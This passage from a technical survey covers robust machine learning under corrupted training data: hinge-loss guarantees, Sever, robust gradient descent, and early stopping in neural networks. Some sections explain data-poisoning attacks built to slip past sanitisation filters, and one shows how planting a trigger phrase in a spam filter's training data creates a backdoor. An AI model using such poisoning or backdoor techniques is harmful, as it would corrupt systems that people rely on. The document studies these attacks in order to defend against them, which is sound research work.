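In *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, Talwar (2020) set out to explain why support vector machines often cope well with bad data in practice. His proof relies on the fact that the gradients must balance at the minimum. It does not try to show that the loss is low, and the trained classifier may have a large loss on many examples that it classifies correctly.

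As before, all points have length at most 1, the clean data have margin γ, and the learner considers w of length at most 1/γ. Talwar adds a condition on the density of the data. He defines the pancake of a clean example in a direction v as the band of examples whose value of y(v·x) is within γ/2 of that example's. The condition is that for every v, all but a fraction β of clean examples have a pancake containing at least a fraction ρ of the clean data.

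Suppose the trained classifier misclassifies an example with such a dense pancake, and take v to be the direction of w. Every clean example in the pancake then has y(v·x) at most γ/2, so y(w·x) is at most 1/2 and the example lies inside the margin. It has the full gradient −yx, which pushes w towards the true direction with a strength of at least γ. There are at least ρ(1 − ε)n such examples, and no other clean example pushes the opposite way. At the minimum, the outliers must cancel this push, but εn outliers of length at most 1 can supply no more than εn. The misclassification is therefore impossible if

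ε < (1 − ε)ργ.

If w has reached its maximum length, the gradients only have to balance in directions perpendicular to w, and the right-hand side falls by a factor of at most 0.87.

The earlier example with an outlier at x = 100 narrowly fails this test, because the 99 clean points push with a total strength of 99 and the outlier with 100. If the outlier were at x = 98, the total loss for w between −0.01 and 1 would be 100 − w. The minimum would be at w = 1, where all the clean points are classified correctly and the outlier has a loss of 99.

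In high dimensions, the error rate can be far below the corruption rate. Suppose each example has 10,000 input features and each class is a Gaussian cluster with standard deviation 0.01 in every direction. The cluster centres lie on opposite sides of the boundary, each at distance 0.15 from it and from the origin. With a margin of 0.1, a pancake extends five standard deviations either way. The pancakes around all but about one example in two million each contain at least half of the clean data. The condition allows about 4% arbitrary outliers, and fewer than one clean example in a million is misclassified. This is consistent with the limit of β/(1 + β), because the argument for that limit relies on a small, isolated group of clean examples, which the density condition excludes.

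Plain hinge loss cannot tolerate much more than this. In the same example, an adversary can put every outlier at distance 1 from the origin, directly opposite one of the cluster centres but with that cluster's label. At w = 0, each outlier then contributes a gradient of size 1, while each clean example contributes an average of 0.15 in the opposite direction. Above a corruption rate of 13%, the outliers' total contribution is larger, and the minimiser points in the wrong direction. A margin of order 1/√d shrinks as the number of inputs, d, grows, and so does the corruption rate that plain hinge loss can tolerate.

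An adversary who can only flip labels is much less dangerous, because the inputs of the flipped examples are spread out like the clean data. Their gradients therefore point in many directions and largely cancel. Talwar shows that the combined gradient of m flipped examples is of order m/√d rather than m, up to a logarithmic factor and the contribution of the cluster centres. Hinge loss therefore tolerates a constant fraction of flipped labels if the margin is at least a large enough multiple of 1/√d. In the Gaussian example, the same calculation gives a tolerance of about 20% for flipped labels, compared with 4% for arbitrary outliers.

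A multiple of 1/√d is a modest margin, because random points of length 1 are typically about that far from any hyperplane. The result still holds if some clean examples violate the margin, because the proof can count them as outliers. The proof also covers logistic loss if the loss is made constant beyond the margin. It only requires training to reach a point where the gradient is small. The proof uses the density condition only in the direction of the trained w, so a learner can check the condition with a small clean validation set.

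### When reweighting is needed

For arbitrary outliers at a rate above order γ, the learner has to stop them from pushing in the same direction. Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, does so by adding a step before training:

1. Discard examples whose inputs are unusually long.
2. Give each remaining example a weight qᵢ between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to at least (1 − ξ)n, where ξ is an upper bound on the fraction of outliers, and the average of qᵢ(v·xᵢ)² must be at most a fixed σ² in every direction v.
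3. Minimise the weighted hinge loss over w of length at most 1/γ.

The second step solves a linear program, which takes polynomial time. It is the same outlier removal that Awasthi, Balcan and Long use in every round, but here the learner needs it only once.

The weights limit the outliers' push for the same reason that the variance certificate limits the error in a mean. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the outliers' combined weighted push by σ√ξ·n, compared with ξn without weights. For the clusters that Shen considers, σ is of order 1/√d. The clean examples in a dense pancake push with strength of order γn, where γ is also at least of order 1/√d. The factors of √d cancel, leaving the condition that √ξ is below a constant. Shen suggests that applying the filter and then minimizing ordinary hinge loss on the remaining examples would probably work as well.

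Shen's theorem was the first to show that an efficient algorithm can tolerate a constant rate of corruption in this setting, but the proof only covers rates up to 1/2³², or about one in four billion. The theorem also requires a margin of at least 16 log(2/β)/√d, where β is the target error, while each cluster has a standard deviation of at most 1/√d in any direction. For a target error of 1%, the margin must be at least 85 times the clusters' standard deviation. Shen made little effort to optimise the constants, but says that this approach cannot reach corruption rates close to one half.

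A variant of the theorem places the margin condition on the cluster centres instead of on every clean example. Both versions allow at most 64 clusters of equal weight, with centres close enough to the origin that they do not dominate the second moment. These conditions are much more specific than Sever's, which allow overlapping classes and noisy labels. But the error rate can be as small as the margin permits without lowering the corruption rate, whereas Sever's bound depends on ε^(1/4).

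Later work has extended the approach to sparse classifiers and to more than two classes. Zeng and Shen (2025) prune clusters of examples instead of reweighting them. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (2026) examines the limits of reweighting and finds a trade-off between the size of the margin and the degree of the sum-of-squares proofs. Shen's paper left open whether an efficient algorithm can tolerate corruption rates close to one half under assumptions like his.

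## How do the methods perform on linear models under attack?

The theorems bound the damage from every possible attack, but the bounds are often loose. Experiments measure the damage only from the attacks that researchers tried, so they can expose a weakness but cannot show that a method is safe. The main experiments with robust gradient descent and Sever come from the papers that introduced these methods in 2018 and 2019.

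### Sever on drug data

Diakonikolas and colleagues first tested Sever on ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the length of w. The task was to predict protein activity from 410 features of a chemical compound. They trained on 3,084 compounds and kept another 1,000 for testing.

They compared Sever with six alternatives. One removes nothing. Four are filters that work like Sever but score each example by its input's distance from the mean, its loss, the length of its gradient, or its gradient's distance from the average gradient. The sixth, RANSAC, fits models to random subsamples and keeps the best one. Sever and the filters ran for four rounds and deleted a fraction ε/2 of the examples in each, or 2ε in total.

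The outliers were designed to make ridge regression return w = 0, a model that predicts zero for every compound. They all sat at nearly the same point, with labels that cancelled the correlation between inputs and labels in the clean data. With 10% outliers, Sever had a mean squared test error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on the original data. The attack raised the error by 0.19 for Sever and 0.28 for the best alternative. Sever's advantage was real but modest over the best alternative, and much larger over the worst.

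On this data set, the attack did little harm below about 5% outliers. At low corruption rates, every method had a lower error than ridge regression on the original data. Diakonikolas and colleagues think this is because the original data contained a few natural outliers, which all the methods removed. At higher rates, most of the alternatives did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly deleted clean examples and so increased the outliers' share of the data. When Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned the attack against Sever instead, Sever's error stayed fairly low.

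### Why the simpler filters missed the outliers

Diakonikolas and colleagues plotted histograms of the scores with 10% outliers. The outliers' distances and losses fell well inside the range of the clean examples, so any cutoff that removed the outliers would also have removed many clean examples. The outliers' Sever scores were in the tail of the distribution, where a cutoff could separate them.

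A calculation based on their synthetic data shows how this can happen. The data set has 5,000 clean examples with 500 independent standard Gaussian inputs and little label noise. Suppose w* has length 1 and the adversary adds 500 outliers at a single point, with labels of size 1. The sum of xy over the clean examples has a length of about 5,250, so the outliers can cancel it if their inputs have length 10.5. Least squares then returns w = 0, and the three simpler scores all fail:

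- **Distance:** clean inputs have length √500, or about 22, so the outliers lie closer to the centre than any clean example.
- **Loss:** at w = 0 the loss is the squared label, which is 1 for the outliers. About a third of the clean examples have a higher loss.
- **Gradient length:** the outliers' gradients have length 10.5, and nearly two thirds of the clean gradients are longer.

Subtracting the average gradient makes no difference, because that average is zero at w = 0. But the outliers' gradients all point in the same direction, while the clean gradients are spread over 500 dimensions. Sever's score along the outliers' direction averages about 3 for clean examples and is 110 for each outlier.

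### Attacks on data sanitisation

Data sanitisation removes suspicious examples before training. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five common filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. Their attacks added 3% poisoned data and were designed to get past such filters. The test error of a support vector machine rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on a set of IMDB film reviews, whichever filter was used. Older attacks, designed without filters in mind, failed against the same defences, so testing only on those attacks would have made the defences look much safer than they were.

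The attacks succeed partly because a filter that removes isolated points will keep a tight group of outliers, however far the group is from the clean data. Outliers can also have a low loss at the parameters the attack produces, as the outlier at x = 100 did in the earlier regression example.

One of the five filters uses singular vectors, as Sever does, but it assumes that clean inputs lie close to a few main directions and removes points far from all of them. A tight group of outliers can create its own main direction and so pass the filter. Sever instead looks for outliers along the direction of largest variance, so grouping them should make them easier for Sever to find.

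Stronger regularisation, such as a larger penalty on the length of w, limits the influence of any one example, but Koh and colleagues found that it generally raised the test error when the defender filtered by distance. They suggest that a heavily regularised model has more difficulty fitting both the clean and the poisoned examples, so its errors on clean data increase.

Some data sets were much harder to attack than others. Earlier work had proved that simple filters limit the damage on two image classification tasks, but could not prove this for the text data sets, Enron and IMDB. Koh and colleagues speculate that the text data sets are more vulnerable because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate. A defence's results on one data set may therefore not hold on another.

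These attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which is more than most real attackers would know. The attacks generally still worked when the defender used a different regularisation strength, a different optimiser or logistic loss, but filtering by loss became much more effective when the optimiser or loss function changed.

### Spam and hidden outliers

Diakonikolas and colleagues used these attacks to test Sever on the Enron data, which has 4,137 training emails, 1,035 test emails and 5,116 features. They tried 96 settings of the attack and filtered each class separately. The test error without outliers was 3%. At a corruption rate of 1%, Sever's highest test error was 7.34%, while the alternatives' errors ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. With a test set this size, the standard error of a 7% error rate is about 0.8 percentage points, which is too small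 to explain the difference. Sever's result is much better than the theoretical guarantee for hinge loss.

At 3% outliers, Sever's highest error was 13.53%. Diakonikolas and colleagues examined 48 attacks, of which 42 never pushed the error above 7% and six caused much higher errors. They traced these higher errors to outliers that the first round could not detect.

In the first round, some outliers had extremely high scores, but a second group had zero gradient because the distorted boundary classified them correctly. After Sever deleted the high-scoring outliers and retrained, some of the second group were misclassified and had high scores too. The experiment allowed only two rounds of deletion, so some of the second group were still in the data when it ended.

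With a third round, the error was at most 7.4% for all six attacks. Sever deleted fewer examples in each round, so the extra round did not increase the total number deleted.

This is good evidence that repeated filtering matters, but weaker evidence that three rounds are enough. Diakonikolas and colleagues added the third round after seeing which attacks had succeeded, and they did not redesign the attacks in response. An adversary who expects three rounds might be able to hide some outliers that only a fourth would catch. The version of Sever in the theorem has no fixed number of rounds, but it requires the value of σ.

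The results were similar on synthetic classification data with 500 features. One attack with 1.5% outliers raised the loss filter's error above 30%. Sever's highest error over 56 attacks at each corruption rate up to 3% was 9.05%, compared with 5.8% on clean data.

### Robust gradient descent

Prasad and colleagues tested robust gradient descent on synthetic regression data in which 10% of the examples were corrupted. The clean inputs were standard Gaussian, every true coefficient was 1, and the noise had variance 0.1. The outliers had labels of zero and inputs d times as large as the clean ones, where d is the number of input dimensions. With 1,000 examples per dimension, ordinary sampling error was negligible.

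As the dimension grew, the distance between the coefficients fitted by robust gradient descent and the true ones stayed near 0.1, which equals σ√ε for these settings. The errors of least squares, Huber's loss, RANSAC, the plug-in estimator and TORRENT (the hard-thresholding method) all increased with dimension. The plug-in estimator's increase was expected because the length of w* here is √d. The error of robust gradient descent grew roughly in proportion to ε, although the theorem guarantees only √ε.

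These outliers would have been easy to detect. With 100 inputs per example, a clean example has length about 10 and an outlier about 1,000, so deleting the longest examples would have removed every outlier. Prasad and colleagues did not include this filter in the comparison. The experiment shows that older regression methods fail when inputs are corrupted, but it does not test robust gradient descent against outliers that look ordinary.

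The classification experiment has the same weakness. Prasad and colleagues flipped the labels of the outliers and greatly enlarged their inputs. In high dimensions, logistic regression then misclassified nearly all the clean test examples, and a support vector machine misclassified about half. The error of robust gradient descent rose only in proportion to ε.

Prasad and colleagues also used regression to reconstruct 192 × 168-pixel photographs of 38 people's faces. The model describes a face as a weighted sum of 20 standard images, called eigenfaces, computed from other photographs. Each pixel is one training example, with the eigenfaces' values at that pixel as the inputs and its brightness as the label. They covered part of each photograph with ten randomly placed 30 × 30 blocks, which hide about a quarter of the pixels after allowing for overlaps.

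| Method | Average reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.21 |
| TORRENT | 0.175 |
| Self-scaled regularised robust regression | 0.13 |
| Robust gradient descent | 0.09 |
| Best possible with these eigenfaces | 0.05 |

The error is the root-mean-square difference from the original photograph, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The third method in the table was designed for this kind of image problem, so the comparison is reasonably demanding. The result is also encouraging because real faces do not follow a linear model exactly. But the blocks change only the labels, and their positions are random, so the experiment tests robustness to accidental damage. Even so, every method failed on some photographs.

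Another set of experiments had heavy-tailed label noise but no adversary. The version of robust gradient descent based on the geometric median was more accurate than least squares and several other methods, even with 12 examples per input. Its advantage shrank as the tails became lighter.

### How demanding were the tests?

Diakonikolas and colleagues ran Sever and the other filters with the true corruption rate, which determined how many examples to delete. They also chose the strength of regularisation using uncorrupted data and then kept it fixed. A real defender has neither advantage, and Koh and colleagues found that a poor choice of regularisation can make an attack more damaging. All the filters had the same advantages, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the error rates. RANSAC had a further advantage because Diakonikolas and colleagues reported the best of its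 models in hindsight.

The attacks on Sever were also weaker than the theory allows, because the adversary only added examples and never deleted clean ones. The spam experiments used the attack settings that harmed Sever most, but those attacks had been designed to get past other filters. Koh and colleagues left designing an attack specifically against Sever to future work. The highest errors reported for Sever are therefore lower bounds on the error a determined adversary could cause.

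More recent experiments on linear regression address different problems. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models*, a 2025 paper on adaptive training methods, adds large random errors to up to 90% of the labels. These errors average zero, so they make least squares noisier without biasing it. They still prevented stochastic gradient descent from converging when it used one example per step. *List-Decodable Regression via Expander Sketching* (2025) corrupts most of the labels, for example 70% of 5,000, but leaves the inputs clean. It compares its method with least squares, ridge regression, Huber regression, RANSAC and another classical method, but not with Sever.

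*Fast Robust Regression via Orthogonal Block Updates* (2026) includes corrupted inputs in simulations where 20% of the examples are high-leverage outliers. The methods differed most in accuracy in this setting. Classical robust regression is also still slow. With 1,500 examples and 400 inputs, one standard estimator took about 15 minutes per fit and another about half an hour. The outliers are generated by a fixed rule, so the simulations do not show what an adversary could do by adapting to the method.

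### Choosing the corruption rate

If the learner's guess for ε is too low, outliers may survive the filtering. A guess that is too high is safer, but it weakens the guarantee and can lead the learner to delete useful data. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, show how to choose among several guesses when the error bound is known. Suppose that an estimator given a guess β has an error of at most f(β) whenever the true rate is no higher than β. The method has three steps:

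1. Run the estimator for a range of guesses, each a fixed factor smaller than the one before.
2. Call a guess b acceptable if, for every larger guess β, the two estimates are at most f(b) + f(β) apart.
3. Return the estimate for the smallest acceptable guess.

For simplicity, suppose the true rate ε is one of the guesses. The estimates for ε and every larger guess are within their error bounds of the truth, so ε is acceptable, and the smallest acceptable guess b is at most ε. The estimate for b is within f(b) + f(ε) ≤ 2f(ε) of the estimate for ε, which is within f(ε) of the truth, so the final error is at most 3f(ε). A variant that requires more computation reduces the factor from 3 to 2, and Jain and colleagues prove that no rule for combining the estimates can guarantee less.

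The factor of 3 limits how useful this is. If f(β) is proportional to √β, the new guarantee is better than the one from using the largest plausible rate only when the true rate is less than a ninth of that largest rate. If ε is known to be at most 10%, for example, the new guarantee is better only when the true rate is below about 1.1%. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) uses a similar grid of guesses, and its error bound also grows by a factor of 3.

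Jain and colleagues leave regression and robust gradient descent to future work. Their argument uses only distances between estimates, so it should also work for regression parameters if the learner is given f. But in regression, f depends on the noise level σ and on how strongly the inputs are correlated. The constants in most theorems are also too loose to be useful here.

If both ε and σ are unknown, the problem can be impossible even for the mean of a single variable. Suppose 90% of the values are 0 and 10% are 10. If the clean data are all zeros and 10% of the values are corrupted, then σ = 0 and an error bound of order σ√ε requires the answer 0. If all the data are clean, then ε = 0 and the same bound requires the answer 1. No estimator can meet the bound in both cases, because the observed data are the same.

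Knowing either ε or σ is enough in this one-variable problem. A learner who knows ε can trim that fraction of the points from each end, and one who knows σ can delete the furthest points until the variance is small enough.

A learner who knows neither needs some other information about the clean data. Prasad and colleagues choose settings with a tournament that takes this information from a probability model of the data. In their synthetic regression experiments, the tournament did about as well as knowing the true ε, but the clean data there followed the assumed model exactly. A small set of trusted examples could also provide the information, but Koh and colleagues regard it as an open question whether such a set is enough to stop an attack without also rejecting unusual clean examples.

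## Do the guarantees extend to neural networks?

Sever's theorem does not require a convex loss. Diakonikolas and colleagues present the method as suitable for non-convex models such as neural networks, but they tested it only on linear models. The theorem guarantees that Sever finds an approximate critical point of the population risk if the clean gradients are well behaved at every permitted setting of the weights. A network's clean gradients usually violate this condition, and even when they meet it, the critical point can be a poor model.

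A very small network is enough to show a bad critical point. It has two layers with one weight each, a and b, and predicts y by abx. Suppose the clean data have y = x and the average of x² is 1. With the squared loss halved, the population risk is

R(a, b) = (ab − 1)²/2.

The risk is zero whenever ab = 1. Its derivatives with respect to a and b are (ab − 1)b and (ab − 1)a. Both are also zero at a = b = 0, where the network predicts zero for every input and has a risk of 1/2. A learner that returned these weights would satisfy the guarantee in Sever's theorem, even on clean data.

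Gradient descent on clean data rarely stops at such a point because small deviations from it grow, but outliers can make it stop. Close to a = b = 0, the true gradient is about as long as the distance from zero. An adversary who can shift the gradient estimate by β can therefore cancel the gradient anywhere within about β of zero.

### Gradients that grow with the weights

In this network, the derivative of one example's loss with respect to b is a(abx − y)x. Multiplying a by 100 and dividing b by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies this derivative by 100. The variance of the clean gradients therefore has no upper limit, even among weights that give the same predictions. The same rescaling works in any network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z.

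Limiting the size of the weights gives a finite bound, but one that grows quickly with depth. Suppose a chain of ten such layers allows every weight to be as large as 2. If all the weights equal 2, the network predicts 1,024x instead of x, and the derivative with respect to each weight is 512 × 1,023x². For standard Gaussian inputs, the gradients then have a standard deviation of about 2.3 million in their widest direction, and Sever's σ must be at least this large. At a corruption rate of 1%, the theorem then guarantees only that the gradient at the returned weights is at most on the order of 230,000, which rules out very little.

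The theorem can allow the standard deviation to grow in proportion to the distance from the best parameters, as it does in least squares. But in a chain of L layers, it can grow as the (2L − 1)th power of the size of the weights, which is the 19th power for ten layers.

The sample size the guarantee requires is also a problem. Sever's corrected sample bound grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of parameters, so for a network with a million weights the bound is at least 10¹⁸ examples, ignoring constants.

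### A model that memorises a false label

Large networks can also fit every training example, including the outliers. Under squared loss, each example's gradient is its residual times the derivative of the prediction, so the gradient is zero when the residual is zero. All of Sever's scores are then zero, and the filter removes nothing.

The earlier data set of 99 clean points and one outlier, with the false label −100 at x = 100, shows what can go wrong. If the model has an extra weight bᵢ for each training example, it predicts wxᵢ + bᵢ for example i. A new example has no extra weight, so the model predicts wx for it. Such a model is an idealised version of a network that recognises individual training examples by their peculiarities.

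For any slope w, setting bᵢ = yᵢ − wxᵢ fits all 100 examples exactly. The training loss therefore cannot distinguish the correct slope of 1 from a slope of −1, and the result depends on how the learner trains. Gradient descent from zero converges to the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is the minimum of

w² + 99(1 − w)² + 10,000(1 + w)².

The minimum is at w = −9,901/10,100, or about −0.98. Least squares without the extra weights gave nearly the same slope, so memorisation has not reduced the harm. In the plain model, Sever deleted the outlier because its score was high. Here every score is zero, so Sever stops after one round and returns a model with an expected squared error of 3.92 on new data.

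This does not contradict the theorem, which requires the average gradient over the clean training examples to be within σ√ε of the population gradient. That condition fails at the memorising weights, where the training average is zero but the population gradient with respect to w is −1.98, because new examples have no extra weight to correct the slope. At a corruption rate of 1%, the condition would hold only if σ were at least 19.8, and a bound of order σ√ε would then allow a gradient as large as the one observed.

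Real networks memorise false labels. In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019), Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak trained a four-layer network with 4.8 million weights on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, with some labels replaced at random. After 200 passes through the data, the network fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly but did poorly on new images.

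Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, never reaches zero, so every example has some gradient. A learner could rank the examples by these tiny gradients, but Sever's theorem gives no reason to expect the outliers to rank highest.

### Why a low average risk allows a backdoor

Even a guarantee of nearly the lowest possible population risk would not rule out backdoor attacks. A backdoor is misbehaviour that an attacker plants in a model and can set off with a trigger, such as an odd phrase in an email. Suppose the attacker fills 1% of a spam filter's training data with spam that contains the phrase and is labelled "legitimate". If one clean email in a million contains the phrase, a model that accepts every email with the phrase makes at most one extra error per million clean emails. But the attacker can get any amount of spam past the filter by including the phrase. Population risk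 does not reflect this because it averages errors over the clean distribution, and the attacker chooses inputs from a different one.

Linear classifiers have the same problem, so convexity does not solve it. Suppose one input records whether the phrase is present, and no clean email contains the phrase. The weight on that input then has no effect on the clean loss, so the clean gradient with respect to it is always zero. The population risk is the same with and without the backdoor, so even minimising it exactly would not help.

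A bound on the distance between the fitted and true parameters would limit the trigger's weight. But the regression theorems that provide such a bound require the clean inputs to vary in every direction, and the trigger input does not vary in the clean data. In a network, many different weights give the same predictions, so the distance from one set of true weights would be a poor measure of the network's error.

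### One neuron

Theorists have proved stronger results for much smaller models. A single neuron predicts y by f(w·x), where f is an activation function such as the ReLU. This model is still hard to train in general. *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (2024) points out that its squared loss can have exponentially many local minima, even with clean labels. The theorems therefore make assumptions about the inputs, often that they are Gaussian.

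When an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt, hardness results rule out efficient algorithms that always achieve the lowest possible squared error for a ReLU, even with Gaussian inputs. *ReLU Regression with Massart Noise* (2021) instead assumes a weaker adversary, who can corrupt each label only with a limited probability, and gives an efficient algorithm that requires few assumptions about the inputs.

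Other researchers keep the stronger adversary and accept an error within a constant factor of the best. *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2023) achieves this for ReLUs and many other activation functions that the learner knows in advance, with milder assumptions about the inputs than earlier work. *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (2025), by the same group, achieves it for Gaussian inputs when the learner does not know f. The function f must only never decrease and not grow too fast, so it may jump, as it does for a halfspace. The algorithm follows a direction designed for this problem instead of the gradient.

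A constant factor in an error bound can matter a lot. If all labels lie between −1 and 1, corrupting 1% of them raises the best achievable squared error by at most 0.04. A factor of 10 would raise this to 0.4. Predicting zero for every input already guarantees an error of at most 1. The factor also multiplies the ordinary label noise, so the bound does not approach the noise level as the corruption rate falls.

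All these results require clean inputs. *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* allows strong contamination of both inputs and labels, for a known, smooth f, standard Gaussian inputs and a w* of length 1. Its proof begins with the curvature of the risk at w*. For a standard Gaussian variable Z, this curvature is

- E[Z²f′(Z)²] along w*, and
- E[f′(Z)²] in every perpendicular direction.

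Neither number depends on the dimension. The curvature changes gradually as w moves away from w*, so if both numbers are positive, the risk is strongly convex within a fixed radius of w*. Inside this region, robust gradient descent works as it does for a convex loss.

To find the region, the learner multiplies each input by its label and looks for the direction in which the products yx have the largest second moment. For suitable f, this direction is w*, up to its sign. A robust version of principal component analysis finds it with an error of order ε^(1/4), and robust gradient descent then reduces the error to order σ√ε. For a fixed corruption rate, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d, up to logarithmic factors, and the running time is nearly linear in the size of the data. The result covers the logistic function and tanh, as well as GELU and Swish, which are common in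 modern networks. It does not cover the ReLU, which has a kink.

The theorem allows only a very small corruption rate in some cases. For f(z) = z², the curvature is 12 along w* and 4 in the other directions, and the paper's condition guarantees convexity only within a radius of about 0.03. Ignoring constants, a starting error of ε^(1/4) is below 0.03 only if fewer than about one example in a million is corrupted. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the region of convexity may be larger.

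### Small networks

*Guarantees on Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data Poisoning Attack* (Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar, 2020) studies two-layer networks whose hidden units all share one weight vector w, as in a simple convolutional network. The adversary leaves the inputs clean but attacks each label with some probability, shifting it by at most θ. To update w, the learner averages the input times the prediction error, multiplies the result by a fixed matrix, and moves w in that direction. Unlike the true gradient, this step leaves out the derivative of the activation function.

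With clean labels, the method converges to the true weights. For a single ReLU with 100 standard Gaussian inputs and a 1% chance of attack on each label, the error in w is at most about 1.05θ with 90% probability. The theorem covers attack probabilities up to about 10% with 100 inputs but only about 1% with 10,000, because the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. Karmakar and colleagues point out that inputs with a larger variance would compensate.

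*Learning Distributions Generated by Single-Layer ReLU Networks* (Bulusu, Joseph and colleagues, 2022) considers a network that turns a hidden Gaussian vector z into the output ReLU(Wz + b). The learner sees only the outputs, under Huber contamination with a corruption rate below one third. If b has no negative entries, each clean output coordinate is positive at least half the time, and its positive values follow a Gaussian cut off at zero. The learner can therefore estimate b and the length of each row of W one coordinate at a time. It estimates the angles between rows from how often two coordinates are large together. The lengths and angles determine WWᵀ, which together with b determines the distribution of the outputs.

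The learner resists outliers by taking the median of batch averages, so more than half of the batches must contain no outliers. At a corruption rate of 1%, outliers can make up about 2% of a coordinate's positive values, so a batch can hold at most about 34 positive values. Sampling error within a batch then limits the accuracy to about 0.17 (1/√34) times the size of W, ignoring constants, even with more data.

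Another approach is to fit a polynomial instead of a network. In *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (2025), the target is a classifier that lies between two low-degree polynomials whose average gap on clean data is small. The algorithm filters the data until the gap is also small on the remaining examples. The lower polynomial then has a low absolute error on these examples, and a convex optimisation finds a polynomial that does at least as well. Convexity avoids bad critical points, but the number of coefficients grows quickly, and a polynomial of degree four in 100 inputs has about 4.6 million.

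### Stopping before the network memorises

A learner can keep the large network and stop training early. To see why this can work, suppose the hundredth example in the memorising model now has x = 1 and the false label −1. All 100 examples update w, but only one updates each extra weight bᵢ. Gradient descent with small steps therefore fits the shared pattern 101 times as fast as the deviations of individual examples. By the time it has fitted 99% of the shared pattern, it has fitted only about 5% of the deviations. The model then predicts 0.88 for the mislabelled example, so it classifies the example correctly. Training has to continue for about 14 times as long before the prediction turns negative.

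Li and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on squared loss. They assume that the inputs form tight clusters, that all inputs in a cluster have the same true label, and that labels lie between −1 and 1 with gaps of at least δ between classes. The adversary may change at most a fraction δ/8 of the labels in each cluster. If the network is wide enough, after a limited number of training steps it gives the correct label for every input in the clusters, including the training examples with false labels.

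The limit of δ/8 ensures that the network's early prediction for each cluster is still nearest to the correct label. Early in training, this prediction is close to the average label in the cluster. Changing a fraction δ/8 of the labels moves the average by at most δ/4, since no label can move by more than 2. The limit allows 25% false labels in each cluster with two classes labelled −1 and 1, and 2.8% with ten evenly spaced classes.

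To fit a false label, the network must give very different outputs for two nearly identical inputs. Li and colleagues prove that its weights must then move at least a distance of order δ/s from their starting values, where s is the distance between the two inputs. In their experiment with handwritten digits, early stopping kept accuracy on the true training labels near 100% even with half the labels corrupted.

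The proof relies on the false labels being spread across the clusters. With 100 equal clusters, an adversary who can choose any 1% of the labels can change all the labels in one cluster, and the network will learn the wrong label for it. Early stopping can also fail when inputs are corrupted. In the memorising model, an outlier at x = 100 dominates the shared pattern, so w moves to about −0.98 in the fast early phase, and stopping early leaves it at that wrong value.

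### Second-order critical points

The two-weight network at the start of this section has a bad critical point at zero, where the risk curves downwards, with curvature −1, as a and b increase together. This is not a second-order critical point, which is a critical point with no such downward direction. Every second-order critical point in this network has ab = 1 and zero risk. In several harder non-convex problems, every second-order critical point is also a best solution.

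*Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* (Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2024) shows how to find approximate second-order critical points under strong contamination. At each step, the algorithm estimates both the gradient and the Hessian with a robust mean estimator. At the final point, the gradient has length of order √ε times the spread of the clean gradients, and any downward curvature is at most of order √ε times the spread of the clean Hessians. Both spreads must be bounded in a region that the algorithm never leaves.

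Estimating the Hessian robustly takes about D²/ε examples for D parameters and a corruption rate of ε. An earlier method estimated only gradients and needed far fewer examples, but it could leave a downward curvature of order (εD)^(1/5). With 10,000 parameters and a corruption rate of 1%, (εD)^(1/5) is about 2.5, so the method might not detect a curvature of −1.

Their main application is low-rank matrix sensing. The learner has to recover an unknown d × d matrix M* of rank r from measurements y, each the sum of the entries of M* weighted by a matrix A of Gaussian numbers, plus noise of standard deviation σ. The adversary can corrupt both A and y. The learner writes its estimate as UUᵀ, where U has only r columns, and the population risk with clean, noiseless measurements is

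‖UUᵀ − M*‖²/2.

This is a larger version of the two-weight example. If A were xxᵀ for some input x, the prediction would be the sum of the squares of r hidden units, as in a small two-layer network. The theorem does not cover that case because it requires the entries of A to be independent.

The algorithm first finds an approximate second-order critical point, which must lie close to a correct solution, and then runs robust gradient descent from there. As U approaches the solution, the clean gradients vary less and the estimates become more accurate. Without noise, the learner can therefore recover M* to any accuracy despite the outliers. With moderate noise, the error is of order qσ√ε, where q is the learner's upper bound on the size of M* divided by the smallest non-zero singular value of M*.

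The tolerated corruption rate is of order 1/(qr)³. The theorem requires an upper bound at least 36 times the largest singular value, so q is at least 36. Even for rank one, the tolerated rate is therefore at most about one corrupted example in 47,000, before constant factors. The method needs about d²r²/ε examples, while an exponential-time search needs only about dr/ε. A Statistical Query lower bound suggests that efficient algorithms cannot avoid the factor d², even for rank one.

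This method is far from practical for large networks. With a million weights and a corruption rate of 1%, it would need about 10¹⁴ examples and a robust estimate of 10¹² second derivatives at each step. A second-order critical point of a deep network may also be a poor model. Even in matrix problems, where these points can be good solutions, Li and colleagues report that an adversary can create bad ones in the training loss just by adding measurements with correct values of y.

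## What has worked when training neural networks on corrupted data?

Most of the methods that have protected real networks look for outliers among the features a network has learned or drop the examples it is slow to fit, rather than estimating the gradient robustly. These methods rely on regularities in how networks learn that usually hold, but an attacker can try to break them.

### Filtering learned features

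Each layer of a network turns its input into a new list of numbers, the features, and the last layer makes its prediction from them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, apply one round of the filter to these features:

1. Train the network on all the data.
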